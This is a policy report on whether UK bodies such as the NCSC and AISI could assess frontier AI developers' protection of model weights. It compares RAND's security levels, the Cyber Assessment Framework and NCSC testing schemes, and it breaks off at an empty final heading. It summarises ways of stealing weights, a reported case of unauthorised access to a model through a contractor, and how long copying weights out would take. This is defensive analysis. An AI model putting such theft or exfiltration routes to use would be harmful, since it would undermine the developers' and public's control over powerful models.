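# Can UK agencies assess the security of frontier AI developers? The National Cyber Security Centre, the AI Security Institute and their powers

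## What would be assessed, against which attackers, and by whom

Frontier AI developers, or labs, are companies such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Developer security means protecting these companies' models, code, staff accounts, offices and computing systems against theft, tampering and insiders. It has become a public matter because the newest models can help an attacker break into computer systems, and whoever steals one gets that help without the company's consent. Two UK public bodies have relevant skills. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the country's technical authority on cyber security, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body that tests AI models.

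### Model weights and the assets around them

A trained model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights, which are set during training. *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026), a UK government call for information from industry, defines them as "the trained parameters that encode a model's capabilities". Producing weights takes enormous amounts of computing, data and research, but using them takes very little. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against a running cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). To use stolen weights, a thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture (the layout of the network into which the numbers fit), and RAND thought a thief might be able to infer the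 architecture from the weights.

Ordinary customers never have access to the weights. They send requests to the developer's servers, where the company can log them, filter out dangerous ones and close accounts. A thief with a copy of the weights can run the model on other machines, where none of these controls apply. NTIA, a US government agency for telecommunications policy, similarly observed that when developers publish weights on purpose, local use limits the capacity to monitor misuse. Developers also train their models to refuse certain requests, and this protection is part of the weights. But a thief can remove this safety training too, as Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights. The developer also cannot recall a stolen copy. By 2024, RAND had counted one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two.

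Weights are in one respect easier to guard than a company's other secrets, because the files run to terabytes and a security team can watch for large transfers and slow them down. Knowledge of how to train a model is much smaller. Thiergart noted that an algorithmic secret may be only a couple of lines of code. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a companion to the 2024 report, found such knowledge in source code, documents, messages and people's heads, and noted that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of it.

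An intruder might also alter the weights instead of stealing them. In a policy framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) included both theft and malicious modification of weights in its definition of a critical safety incident. Thiergart described covert sabotage by a rival state, with early effects that would be gradual and very hard to detect.

Staff accounts matter because attackers can use them to reach everything else. RAND listed 38 methods of stealing weights, in nine groups, and many don't require sophisticated code: using leaked passwords, bribery, extortion, having a spy apply for a job, or finding a second copy of the weights that was left unprotected by mistake. Strong defences against one group of methods do not make up for weak defences against another. An assessor who looked only at the main data centre would miss most of the five settings in which RAND said weights need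 protection: training, research, the company's internal use, the public service, and copies that run on another organisation's premises.

### Capability evaluations, safeguard tests and security assessments

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. In 2026, for instance, AISI compared the hacking abilities of open models, whose weights anyone can download, with those of closed ones. The recent open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, open models had been six to ten months behind.

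A safeguard test checks whether somebody can get round a model's protections against misuse. Anthropic's assessment of its own protections became public on 30 November 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on slowing AI development. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei wrote the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests, fell below the standard it thought more capable models require.

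A security assessment examines the company. Assessors may review evidence such as network designs and access records, simulate an attack, or do both. In the demanding assessment RAND describes, an elite, well-funded outside team with access to designs and code tests for malicious insiders as well as intruders. For the best-defended systems, RAND adds attempts to extract the model's weights, both by hand and with automated tools.

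Public debate conflates these, partly because all of them are called "security". Johnson's headline describes Anthropic as acting "to address security", but most of the steps in the article are misuse filters, controls on the model's own behaviour, and outside evaluators with "employee-like access" to models. A company could do well on all of that and still keep its weights on a badly protected server. Similarly, finding that a model is good at hacking does not show how hard the model is to steal. Capability results still bear on security, because the theft of a more capable model would matter more, and several developers have policies that tie their security measures to a model's capabilities.

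An incident at Anthropic in April 2026 illustrates the difference. On 7 April, the company announced a programme giving selected companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release, so that they could strengthen their defences. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that a handful of people in a private chat group gained access that day. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed where the model was by using that person's access and information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from the AI training startup Mercor. The group reportedly still had access more than two weeks later but had not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment and, according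 to The Next Web, that it had no evidence of any effect on its core systems.

None of these reports describes a theft of weights. The group used the model where it was hosted, so Anthropic could in principle cut off their access. Still, the reported weakness was a contractor's access and a guessable location, which a security assessment that covered suppliers should check for, but capability evaluations and safeguard tests do not.

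### RAND's security levels and where developers stand

Security can only be assessed against a particular kind of attacker, so RAND's scale has five security levels, SL1 to SL5, that correspond to increasingly strong attackers. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND developed the scale with help from interviews with 32 experts in national security, information security and AI.

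| Level | Attackers the system should withstand | Examples of the testing RAND expects |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers making untargeted attacks | Internal reviews |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate efforts | External reviews; rewards for outsiders who report flaws |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, well-funded terrorist groups, insiders | Continuous attempts at intrusion; an elite outside team |
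| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Attempts to extract the weights; testers with experience of intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | An active search for crucial flaws that nobody has yet reported |

For a government, the step from SL3 to SL4 probably matters most, because that is where the defences should start to hold against foreign states. SL4 covers the kind of operation that a leading state can mount more than 100 times a year, and SL5 covers the few that such a state prioritises. RAND calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. At SL5, weights that are not in live use must also be kept on a network with no connection to the outside world. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 to be "currently not possible" and expected that reaching it would take help from the national security community.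 Work on a detailed specification is at an early stage, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, is a first revision.

An assessor could not certify companies against this scale as it stands, because RAND offered the levels as guidance and said they were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

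Public estimates of developers' current security levels are informed guesses. The summary of an earlier talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, put most labs at SL2 to SL3. In May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads a cross-industry group called the SL5 Task Force, gave a personal estimate that most were finishing SL2 and moving solidly into SL3, a few might be starting on SL4, and some were much lower. Thiergart said that nobody had stated this publicly.

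The most recent public estimate, in the spring 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap*, rates frontier companies as "broadly equivalent" to SL3, but the evidence is thin. A footnote cites a February 2026 report in which Anthropic described two relevant measures. One, a rule that only approved programs may run, is on the SL4 list. The other, a limit on outgoing traffic, comes close to an SL4 measure but is enforced in the network, where SL4 requires hardware. The essay has less evidence for OpenAI. It also treats Anthropic's lapses that spring as signs of "a low baseline security posture", which is hard to reconcile with a rating of SL3.

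None of these estimates is based on a published inspection. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the companies' own safety frameworks sometimes lack "genuinely independent audits". The absence of publicly known breaches would not show that a company is secure, since many of RAND's national security interviewees said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

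Attackers are also improving. The NCSC warned in a December 2026 blog post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, that progress in frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". If AI gives criminals skills that only states had in 2024, defences that would have earned SL3 that year may no longer stop the criminals SL3 was meant for. Ratings would therefore need to be dated and regularly renewed.

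### The two agencies

The NCSC is part of GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, and the July 2026 reorganisation of government departments did not move it. It publishes security guidance, takes reports of cyber incidents and warns the country about threats. In November 2026 it said in *Cyber chief*, a release for its annual review, that the UK would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. The main reason to consider it as an assessor is its place inside an intelligence agency. RAND wants testers at SL4 to have experience of intelligence agencies, and few private firms are likely to have as much as GCHQ.

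AISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. It reports on its website that it has £66 million a year in funding, more than 100 technical staff, and access to leading models before their release. It also advises ministers. Its directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in late November 2026 (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations".

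AISI used to belong to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), dated 22 July, the government said that it would share out DSIT's functions and move responsibility for AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government that supports the prime minister. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), dated 23 September, is consistent with the move having gone ahead. AISI's website still named DSIT at the end of November, most likely because nobody had updated it.

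The NCSC and AISI already work together on protecting model weights. The January 2026 call for information came out of a joint research programme between DSIT, AISI and the NCSC. Its topics include hardware that shields data while a computer is using it, and ways to check that a system is running exactly the weights its owner approved. The programme develops and tests technology but does not inspect companies. Officials were still asking industry what "evidence, assurance approaches, or testing" would build confidence in a protective measure, which suggests that the government had no settled method of its own for judging one at the start of 2026.

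No official proposal published by 6 December 2026 appears to name the NCSC or AISI as an assessor of developers' security. The NCSC knows how states attack, and AISI knows the models and works with the companies that make them. Could either agency test a developer's own defences, and on what authority?

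## The Cyber Assessment Framework and how it would apply to an AI developer

The UK already has a standard method for examining an organisation's cyber defences, the Cyber Assessment Framework (CAF), which the NCSC wrote for organisations that provide services the country depends on. No CAF assessment of a frontier AI developer appears to be public. But the core of the framework is the same for every sector, so it is possible to work out what an assessor would look at in an AI company and how much the grades would mean.

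### Objectives, outcomes and grades

The current version, the NCSC's *Cyber Assessment Framework 4.0*, came out in 2025. It has four broad objectives containing 14 principles, which break down into 41 "contributing outcomes". An assessor grades each outcome separately.

| Objective | Principles | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| A. Managing security risk | Governance; risk management; asset management; supply chain | 9 |
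| B. Protecting against cyber attack | Policies and procedures; identity and access control; data security; system security; resilient networks and systems; staff awareness and training | 20 |
| C. Detecting cyber security events | Security monitoring; threat hunting | 7 |
| D. Minimising the impact of incidents | Response and recovery planning; lessons learned | 5 |

An outcome describes a result and leaves the organisation to decide how to reach it. Outcome B2.c, for example, is that the organisation closely manages its privileged users, meaning administrators and anyone else whose account can change settings or reach data that ordinary staff cannot. Each outcome comes with a table of "indicators of good practice", short statements that the assessor compares with the facts. The table for B2.c lists shared administrator accounts as a sign of failure and separate, closely monitored accounts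 for administrative work as a sign of success.

An outcome is normally graded "achieved" only if every statement in the "achieved" column is true, although an assessor can accept another measure that serves the same purpose. One true statement in the "not achieved" column is normally enough for that grade. Thirty-two outcomes also have a middle grade, "partially achieved", with its own list of conditions. The NCSC wants assessors to reserve it for partial work that brings a specific, worthwhile benefit. The other nine outcomes, including board direction and asset management, are graded either achieved or not achieved.

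The NCSC describes grading as mainly a matter of expert judgement and warns against using the indicators as a checklist. That helps with an organisation as unusual as an AI lab, because an assessor can consider things that no indicator mentions. But two competent assessors could give different grades on the same evidence, especially where an indicator depends on a word like "appropriate".

Version 4.0 was the first update since April 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *NCSC updates CNI Cyber Assessment Framework*. Futurescot describes two new outcomes. To achieve A2.b, on understanding attackers, an organisation must know the methods of "capable and well-resourced" attackers, work out the steps one of them would take to reach a likely target, and justify a defensive measure at each step. A4.b covers secure software development, including the security of the environments where programmers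 write and test code. Local Digital's *Answers to your questions about the CAF for local government*, an official guide for councils, also lists better coverage of AI-related risks and changes to monitoring and threat hunting (searching for intruders that automatic alarms have missed). Councils planned to move to version 4.0 only from September 2026, so a CAF result is hard to interpret unless it states the version.

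The indicators that cover AI deal with organisations that use it, and none of the 41 outcomes mentions model weights. Under these indicators, an organisation should restrict what an automated decision-making system can do, understand how it works and be able to replicate its decisions. The last condition would be hard to meet for a developer that lets AI agents run parts of its own cluster, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and the same request can lead to different actions.

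### Who sets the target and who checks

An assessor compares the 41 grades with a profile rather than adding them up to a score. A profile lists the outcomes an organisation should achieve fully, those it need only achieve partially, and sometimes those that do not apply. The NCSC's *Cyber Assessment Framework* web pages describe a profile as a target set against a level of attacker capability, with Basic and Enhanced versions. A regulator or other oversight body decides which target its sector must meet.

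The NCSC says that it has no regulatory responsibilities and that setting targets is not its job. It therefore does not decide how well anyone must defend against state attackers, though it is probably the agency that knows most about them. No CAF profile for AI developers appears to exist, and a body with authority over those developers would have to adopt one before a CAF grade could count as a pass or a failure.

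An organisation can assess itself against the CAF, or it can be assessed by a regulator or by a qualified firm acting for the regulator, such as one the NCSC has approved. GovAssure, the scheme that applies the CAF to critical government systems, combines self-assessment with an outside check. UK Government Security, which publishes the scheme's guidance, says the government built two CAF profiles of its own by modelling likely attacks and does not publish them.

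A round of GovAssure takes about nine months. In the 2025/26 timetable, set out in UK Government Security's *GovAssure newsletters*, departments spent September and October deciding which systems to assess, and had until January to grade themselves. Reviewers checked the grades in February and March, and departments drew up improvement plans in April and May. Some organisations had a peer review instead of an independent one. Peer review would suit AI developers badly, because their peers are their competitors. Nine months is also a long time in this industry, where a company might rebuild much of its computing system in that time.

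Under UK Government Security's *GovAssure detailed contributing outcome summary guidance*, the department writes a summary of up to 1,500 words for each outcome, so the summaries for all 41 outcomes can total more than 60,000 words. The reviewer reads them alongside the department's answers on each indicator and the supporting evidence, and can lower or raise the grade the department gave itself.

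UK Government Security's *Independent Assurance Review Report* (2026) is a 55-page sample of the report a review produces, written about an invented "Ministry of Ministries". It starts with an executive summary, goes through the outcomes under each objective, and ends with a full table of risks and recommendations. It is marked OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE. A similar report on an AI developer would presumably be at least as confidential, because it would list the company's weaknesses. The public might learn that a lab had been assessed without learning the results.

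### What GovAssure found in government

The best public evidence of how CAF assessment performs comes from the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament. Its report *Government cyber resilience* (29 January 2025) found that several controls fundamental to departments' resilience, including asset management, monitoring and response planning, were at low levels of maturity. *Cyber threat to UK government is severe and advancing quickly*, its release on the same findings, said that 58 critical systems had been independently assessed by August 2024 and that the assessments had found significant gaps.

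*Government cyber resilience*, a digest by Poland's state audit office (NIK), gives a larger figure of 72 systems across 35 departments for GovAssure's first year. The extra systems are probably ones whose independent review was unfinished in August.

So reviewers using the CAF can find serious weaknesses, and they found these in systems that departments themselves regarded as critical. The figures describe the systems after review and do not separate the gaps that departments had already admitted from those that the reviewers discovered, so they cannot show how far departments had overrated themselves. The case for an outside check therefore rests more on the reviewer's power to change a grade after seeing the evidence than on a measured error rate.

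A review can also find gaps that a department lacks the staff to fix. One in three cyber security roles in government was vacant or filled by temporary staff in 2023–24, and in several departments more than half the security team's posts were empty. Frontier developers can pay more than departments, so they may find it easier to act on a review.

The auditors' other finding matters more for AI companies. In March 2024 departments were still using at least 228 "legacy" systems, old technology that is hard to maintain, and the government did not know how vulnerable these were to attack. Grades cover only the systems that somebody chose to assess. An AI developer could get excellent grades for its main cluster while a forgotten copy of the weights remained on a research server that was left out of the assessment.

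### A worked example

Harrow Lane is a fictional London developer, used here as an example. It trains frontier models and keeps the weights on a cluster of machines rented from a cloud provider.

Before grading anything, the assessor and the company must agree on Harrow Lane's "essential function", because almost every outcome refers to one. An electricity company's function is keeping the power on, and an attack does harm by interrupting it. But copying an AI model's weights doesn't interrupt the chatbot that customers use. The CAF's data security principle covers unauthorised access, changes or deletion that could harm the essential function, so if Harrow Lane described its function as serving customers, the theft of its weights might hardly count. Suppose, then, that the assessor insists on defining the function as keeping the weights confidential and unaltered while staff and customers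 use the models.

| Outcome | What the reviewer finds | Harrow Lane's own grade | Reviewer's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| B2.c Privileged users | Twelve named administrators with physical login keys, separate accounts for administrative work, and access rights that expire each day. Also one shared emergency account. | Achieved | Not achieved |
| A4.a Supply chain | A full list of suppliers and subcontractors, security terms in the contracts, and proof that suppliers can resist common threats. Nothing about stronger attackers. | Achieved | Partially achieved |
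| C1.a Logging and monitoring | Detailed, searchable logs from the machines that serve customers. Patchy logs from the research machines. A record of every outside address that either group connects to. | Partially achieved | Partially achieved |
| B3.c Stored data | Encrypted weights, three copies with a documented reason for each, secured backups, and an outside firm's check of how the company handles its encryption keys. | Achieved | Achieved |

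Harrow Lane manages its administrators well in nearly every respect, but it still gets a grade of "not achieved" because access through a shared account is one of the statements in that column. Staff had left the account out of their summary because they thought of it as an emergency tool, and the reviewer found it on a list of accounts exported from the cluster. A more lenient reviewer might have accepted the account if the password was kept under seal and every use set off an alarm. The company could probably fix the problem within days, and the grade would then change.

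The supply chain grade is harder to improve. Harrow Lane meets the conditions for "partially achieved", which concern common threats. To reach "achieved", it must also consider factors such as its suppliers' ownership and nationality, and its critical suppliers must be able to show that they can resist capable and well-resourced attackers. The most critical supplier is the cloud provider, which owns the machines and employs the people who can physically access them. Harrow Lane can pass on only the evidence that the provider is willing to share, so a company outside the assessment controls much of the security that matters. This outcome also covers contractors' accounts, like the one that outsiders used to reach Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Unrestricted or unmonitored supplier access is normally enough on its own for a grade of "not achieved".

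For monitoring, the middle grade allows logs that cover only some areas. An intruder who knew this would target the research machines, particularly if one of the three copies was there.

### What the outcomes leave out

Harrow Lane earned its "achieved" for stored data, but the grade is weak evidence of whether an attacker could steal the weights. Suppose an attacker takes over one administrator's session. The machines that answer customers' requests have to decrypt the weights to use them. If the administrator's account has enough privileges, the attacker may be able to copy the decrypted weights from those machines, and would then only need to send the copy out of the network.

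No outcome in version 4.0 limits how much data can leave a system. Under the closest ones, organisations should have strong defences at the network boundary, keep data flows simple enough to monitor, and watch traffic crossing the boundary. These measures might reveal a theft under way, but they would not necessarily slow it down. At 10 gigabits per second, a two-terabyte file takes less than half an hour to copy out. A cap of 10 megabits per second on outgoing traffic would stretch that to about 18 days, which gives a security team a good chance of noticing. A cap is practical because the text that a model sends to customers is tiny compared with its weights. However, a company that moves weights between data centres would need exceptions, and an assessor would have to examine those closely.

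The CAF has a similar gap for data in use. It has separate outcomes for data in transit, in storage, on mobile devices and on equipment awaiting disposal, but none for data that a processor is working on. Model weights are in that state for most of the time they are in service. Officials have made this one of the topics of their joint research programme on protecting weights.

The CAF's emphasis on keeping services running can also conflict with keeping model weights secret. To achieve the outcome on resilient design, an organisation has to deal with geographical weaknesses, for instance by replicating systems at another site. This is clearly good for a water company, but for an AI developer it can mean another full copy of the weights, with its own administrators and physical security. An assessor who noticed the conflict could resolve it by requiring equal protection for every copy.

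The NCSC allows a sector to have its own profile, its own interpretation of the indicators, and extra outcomes where the common core is inadequate. For example, an extra outcome on exporting model weights might grade a company "not achieved" if any one person or program could send out a complete copy. "Partially achieved" might require two people to approve each export and an alarm on every large transfer. "Achieved" might require a cap on exports, enforced by hardware that administrators cannot reconfigure, and outside testers who have tried to get a file past it. Such a table would not be hard to write. The NCSC invites oversight bodies to contact it about support for using the CAF in their sectors, but no oversight body for AI developers has done so.

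### The AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and the ETSI standard

In January 2025 the government published a voluntary code on the cyber security of AI, which now has a European successor. ETSI, a European standards organisation, issued a first specification that April, with 13 principles and 72 more detailed provisions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*. In December, ETSI published a revised version, EN 304 223, as a full European Standard. *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, by the British technology trade body techUK, traces the standard to the UK code and to guidelines by the NCSC and its American counterpart, CISA. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) also shows the link to the UK code, as it still contains a stray reference to "the voluntary Code".

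Unlike the CAF, the standard mentions model weights, in one provision: where training data or weights could be confidential, developers "shall put proportionate protections in place". It does not define "proportionate" or specify which attackers the protections should withstand, so a company could claim to comply whether it prepares only for petty criminals or for a foreign intelligence service.

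Other provisions are more concrete. Developers must keep an inventory of their assets, control access to models and training systems, and do development work in separate environments where people have only the access they need. If they let outside customers query a model, they must apply controls, such as rate limits, against attacks made through queries. They should also check that a model's answers do not let users reverse engineer its non-public aspects. These last two provisions help address the copying of a model's abilities through queries, which no CAF outcome covers.

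| Protection for weights | CAF 4.0 | ETSI EN 304 223 |
|---|---|---|
| Control of administrators' access | Detailed, with grades | General requirement |
| Knowing where every copy is | Covered under data security | Covered by the asset inventory |
| Cap on copying weights out | None | None |
| Protection while a processor uses them | None | None |
| Defence against copying through queries | No specific outcome | Access controls and checks on outputs |
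| Strength of attacker | Depends on the profile | Not stated |

ETSI uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Developers "shall" put every model through a security assessment process before releasing it to operators or users, but they only "should" use independent testers, so a company could meet the requirement with its own staff. The requirement also allows testing to happen too late to prevent theft, because the weights are worth stealing as soon as training has produced a capable model, which may be months before anyone outside the development team uses it. And the provision covers models, applications and systems, so a developer might satisfy it by testing how the model responds to malicious inputs, without ever examining the servers that hold the weights.

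ETSI's standard has a companion document on how to assess conformity, so a reviewer would not have to invent a procedure. The standard would be a useful supplement to the CAF as a list of risks peculiar to AI. However, it would not supply the missing measures against copying weights out, and it is less useful than the CAF for telling strong defences from mediocre ones.

### Would a good result mean anything against a state?

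The NCSC says an organisation that achieved all 41 outcomes would be "some way beyond" the bare minimum of basic cyber hygiene. That is well short of a guarantee that the organisation could keep out the most capable states.

Several indicators cover more than ordinary criminals. For the highest grades on understanding threats, supply chain and software development, an organisation must prepare for capable and well-resourced attackers. That phrase could describe a state agency or a large criminal group, and an assessor would have to decide which attackers it included. The system design outcome is that an attacker who exploits any single vulnerability should not be able to disrupt the essential function. In practice that implies at least two barriers, which is the number of layers RAND asks for at SL3 but fewer than it asks for at its two levels for state attackers. The outcome on managing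 vulnerabilities is about known ones, while the most capable states can use flaws that nobody else has found.

A GovAssure reviewer works from summaries, answers and supporting evidence. These can show that a company has a rule about administrator accounts and that the accounts match it, but they are much weaker evidence of what would happen if a skilled team spent six months trying to get in. The review does not include an attempt to break in, although the CAF does reward organisations that commission outside tests of their vulnerabilities.

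A government could still learn a lot from a bad result. State agencies don't need to use a rare flaw against a company with shared passwords, and many of the methods on RAND's list for stealing weights are mundane. If Harrow Lane did not know who could administer its cluster, no other measure would make it safe from a state. A CAF review could therefore identify developers that cannot keep weights secure much more reliably than it could confirm that a developer can. Testing whether a developer with good grades could withstand a skilled opponent requires simulating an attack on its live systems. The NCSC has a new scheme for this, called Cyber Adversary Simulation.

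## NCSC-assured testing and simulated attacks

The NCSC launched Cyber Adversary Simulation (CyAS) on 11 November 2026. Private firms, rather than NCSC staff, carry out the simulated attacks. The NCSC writes a standard, checks firms against it and publishes a list of those that pass. Organisations then choose and pay a firm from the list. The NCSC runs three other schemes in much the same way: CHECK for penetration tests, the Cyber Resilience Audit for assessments against the CAF, and a network of test facilities for products. A frontier developer could probably buy a service under each of them today.

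| Scheme | What the firm does | What comes out | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHECK | Tries to break into an agreed system | Vulnerabilities and recommended fixes | The customer, and usually the NCSC |
| Cyber Resilience Audit | Compares the organisation with the CAF | An independent audit | The customer and any oversight body |
| Cyber Adversary Simulation | Imitates a state or criminal attack | How well the organisation prevented, detected and responded to it | The customer; regulators are exploring how to use the scheme |
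| Cyber Resilience Test Facilities | Test a connected product | A report against set principles | The maker, and customers who rely on the report |

### Penetration tests under CHECK

The NCSC's *CHECK penetration testing* defines a penetration test as an attempt to breach some or all of a system's security with the tools and techniques an adversary might use. The agency developed CHECK for government departments, other public bodies and critical infrastructure. But any organisation can use it, according to *A buyers guide to CHECK in 2025* by Pen Test Partners, a firm that sells such tests.

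Under the NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024), everyone on a test team needs a professional title in security testing and at least SC clearance, the level of government vetting for regular access to secret material. The testing firm and the customer agree which system to test, which attackers to consider and how much time a thorough test needs, and the customer provides its network diagrams. The testers then typically try to get in from outside, gain extra privileges from an ordinary account, and move from one machine to others.

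The testers and the customer stay in contact so that both know which tests are under way. This keeps the test safe but makes it a poor way to find out whether a security team would notice an unexpected intruder. The customer can also put critical parts of the system off limits, which the testers then have to judge indirectly, for instance by comparing software versions with lists of known flaws. An AI developer might well exclude the machines that serve its models to users, which also hold the decrypted weights. The testers' report must at least record such restrictions.

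Testing firms send the NCSC every CHECK report on a system classified below SECRET, while customers keep the others and show them to the agency on request. The NCSC acknowledges in its *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer's Guide* (2024) that some customers are uncomfortable with this. It promises to use the reports only to check the quality of firms' work and to study trends, with the results anonymised. So if Harrow Lane, the fictional developer from the CAF example, bought a CHECK test, the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, would hold a list of its vulnerabilities, but nobody there would have the job of deciding whether Harrow Lane was secure.

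The NCSC also says it has not assessed any CHECK firm's ability to research specialist technologies, and it tells buyers to verify firms' claims of such expertise themselves. It gives industrial equipment as an example, but the same limit probably applies to a cluster of many thousands of AI chips with its own networking and software.

### Audits and product tests

The Cyber Resilience Audit (CRA) offers organisations outside central government an external check similar to GovAssure's. The NCSC's *CRA Scheme Standard* (2024) defines it as an independent audit against a cyber security standard such as the CAF. Catherine H, the NCSC's head of assured professional schemes, explained in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Opens Cyber Resilience Audit Scheme to Applicants* that the NCSC designed the scheme around the requirements common to all oversight bodies. Catherine H later announced in *Cyber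 Resilience Audit (CRA) scheme launches for assured CAF-based audits* that organisations could start buying audits from an "initial - but growing" list of firms. The list was still growing in July 2026, when Wavenet (2026), a British managed services company, announced its approval.

UKAuthority's *NCSC launches Cyber Resilience Audit scheme* reports that the scheme is open to all organisations and that the first oversight bodies to adopt it were the Department of Health and Social Care, NHS England and Northern Ireland's Department of Finance. Harrow Lane could therefore choose to commission an audit. The auditor could give an outside opinion on Harrow Lane's grades, but could not say whether they were good enough, because there is no CAF profile for AI developers.

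The NCSC's Cyber Resilience Test Facilities are private laboratories that assess internet-connected products for the companies that make them. Infinum, which owns one of the facilities, says there are four in the UK in its undated announcement *We Became One of Only Four NCSC-Certified Cyber Resilience Test Facilities*. Another operator, GRC Solutions, says it completed the first evaluation, which was for a maker of security products.

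These facilities use "principles-based assurance". Kannath, of the IT company CGI, which also runs a facility, describes it as a structure of claims, arguments and evidence. The maker claims its product has some security property, argues why, and supplies evidence a tester can check. For example, an AI developer might claim that nobody can reach the weights through its public chatbot. It could argue that its internet-facing machines have no permission to read the weight files, and its evidence would include the machines' settings and the results of attempts to bypass them. This approach suits new technology better than a fixed checklist because the developer can explain an unusual design and the tester can challenge the explanation.

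The method's "development" principles assess the vendor's own security, including its development environment where appropriate (NCSC, 2024). For a frontier developer, that environment holds the most valuable weights. However, the NCSC's *Principles Based Assurance (PBA)* says that these tests assess resilience against a "commodity threat", which in practice means attackers with widely available tools. The tests also concentrate on a product's public-facing connections. A good report from a test facility would therefore help people buying an AI product, but would provide almost no evidence about whether a state could steal the weights. The method could be more useful than the existing scheme if somebody wrote a set of claims about protecting weights from stronger attackers.

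### Cyber Adversary Simulation

CyAS is the only one of the four schemes meant to imitate a state attacker. Chapman (2026), in *NCSC launches new CyAS scheme to bolster UK cyber resilience*, says it is meant to test how an organisation's defences perform against the methods of a real state or criminal attacker. The NCSC's *Adversary simulation*, a guide for medium-sized and large organisations, says such tests cover an organisation's ability to prevent, detect and respond to attacks.

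The firm first researches the customer's technology and exposure, then writes an attack plan specific to that customer. Testers may create their own exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) or combine physical with digital intrusion, according to Shepherd (2026), in *NCSC puts critical infrastructure to the test with new assessment scheme*. At a scoping meeting before the test, the customer can specify effects on its business that the testers must avoid. A clean-up afterwards closes security holes that the test opened or found.

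The NCSC says that testers should not be "constrained by documented tactics, techniques and procedures", in a statement quoted in *NCSC Launches Cyber Adversary Testing to Help Build Resilience* (Muncaster, 2026). This is sensible for AI developers in particular, because few thefts of model weights have become public and a tester who stuck to documented cases would have very little to copy.

The scheme is still small and new, running as a "minimum viable product" (a basic first version) while the NCSC measures demand and refines the method. ThreatCluster's *Launch of Cyber Adversary Simulation Scheme Standards* (2026), an automated summary of the scheme's documents, lists separate standards for the company, the technical work and the report, and a framework for testers' competence. Members can subcontract only to other members, which would help a developer track who knew about its weaknesses.

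Harrow Lane could probably take part. The trade publication DIGIT reports that the NCSC designed CyAS for any organisation that is mature and critical enough. No official list shows whether a frontier developer counts as critical. Maturity matters in practice because a company that has not dealt with its shared passwords will pay a great deal for a simulated attack that reveals what a cheaper CAF audit would have found, so it makes sense to do the audit first.

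### How the Bank of England tests banks

The Bank of England and the two main financial regulators have used simulated attacks to supervise British banks since 2014, under a scheme called CBEST. The testing company DeepStrike describes the scheme as "intelligence-led". The industry body CREST accredits the firms that carry out the attacks.

A CBEST test starts with scoping, when the bank and its supervisors decide which services matter most and which systems those services need. Next, a threat intelligence firm works out who would want to attack the bank and how, and turns that into scenarios. A team of testers then acts out the scenarios on the bank's live systems. In the last phase, the bank writes a plan to fix the weaknesses, and its supervisors follow it up.

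The simulated attack has to target live systems because a copy would lack the organisation's real staff and accumulated mistakes. NCC Group, a British security company, says CBEST-style tests involve live users, real exploits and business-critical systems. They can cover how easily staff are deceived and how the organisation handles a crisis, as well as technical defences.

Banks have their own reason to take part. NCC Group says demand for these tests often comes from senior leaders who need to know how vulnerable their organisation is. A bank would also find it awkward to refuse, because the request comes from its supervisors, who can inspect it and demand information by other means. A refusal would probably bring closer scrutiny without keeping much secret.

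An AI developer's leaders may be just as curious about their defences, but no UK supervisor backs the request for a test. This affects the quality of a test as well as whether it happens. A bank's supervisors have a say in the scope, so the bank cannot quietly leave out its weakest system. Under CyAS as it stands, Harrow Lane would negotiate the scope with a testing firm that it was paying and that presumably wanted to be hired again.

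### A test built around the theft of weights

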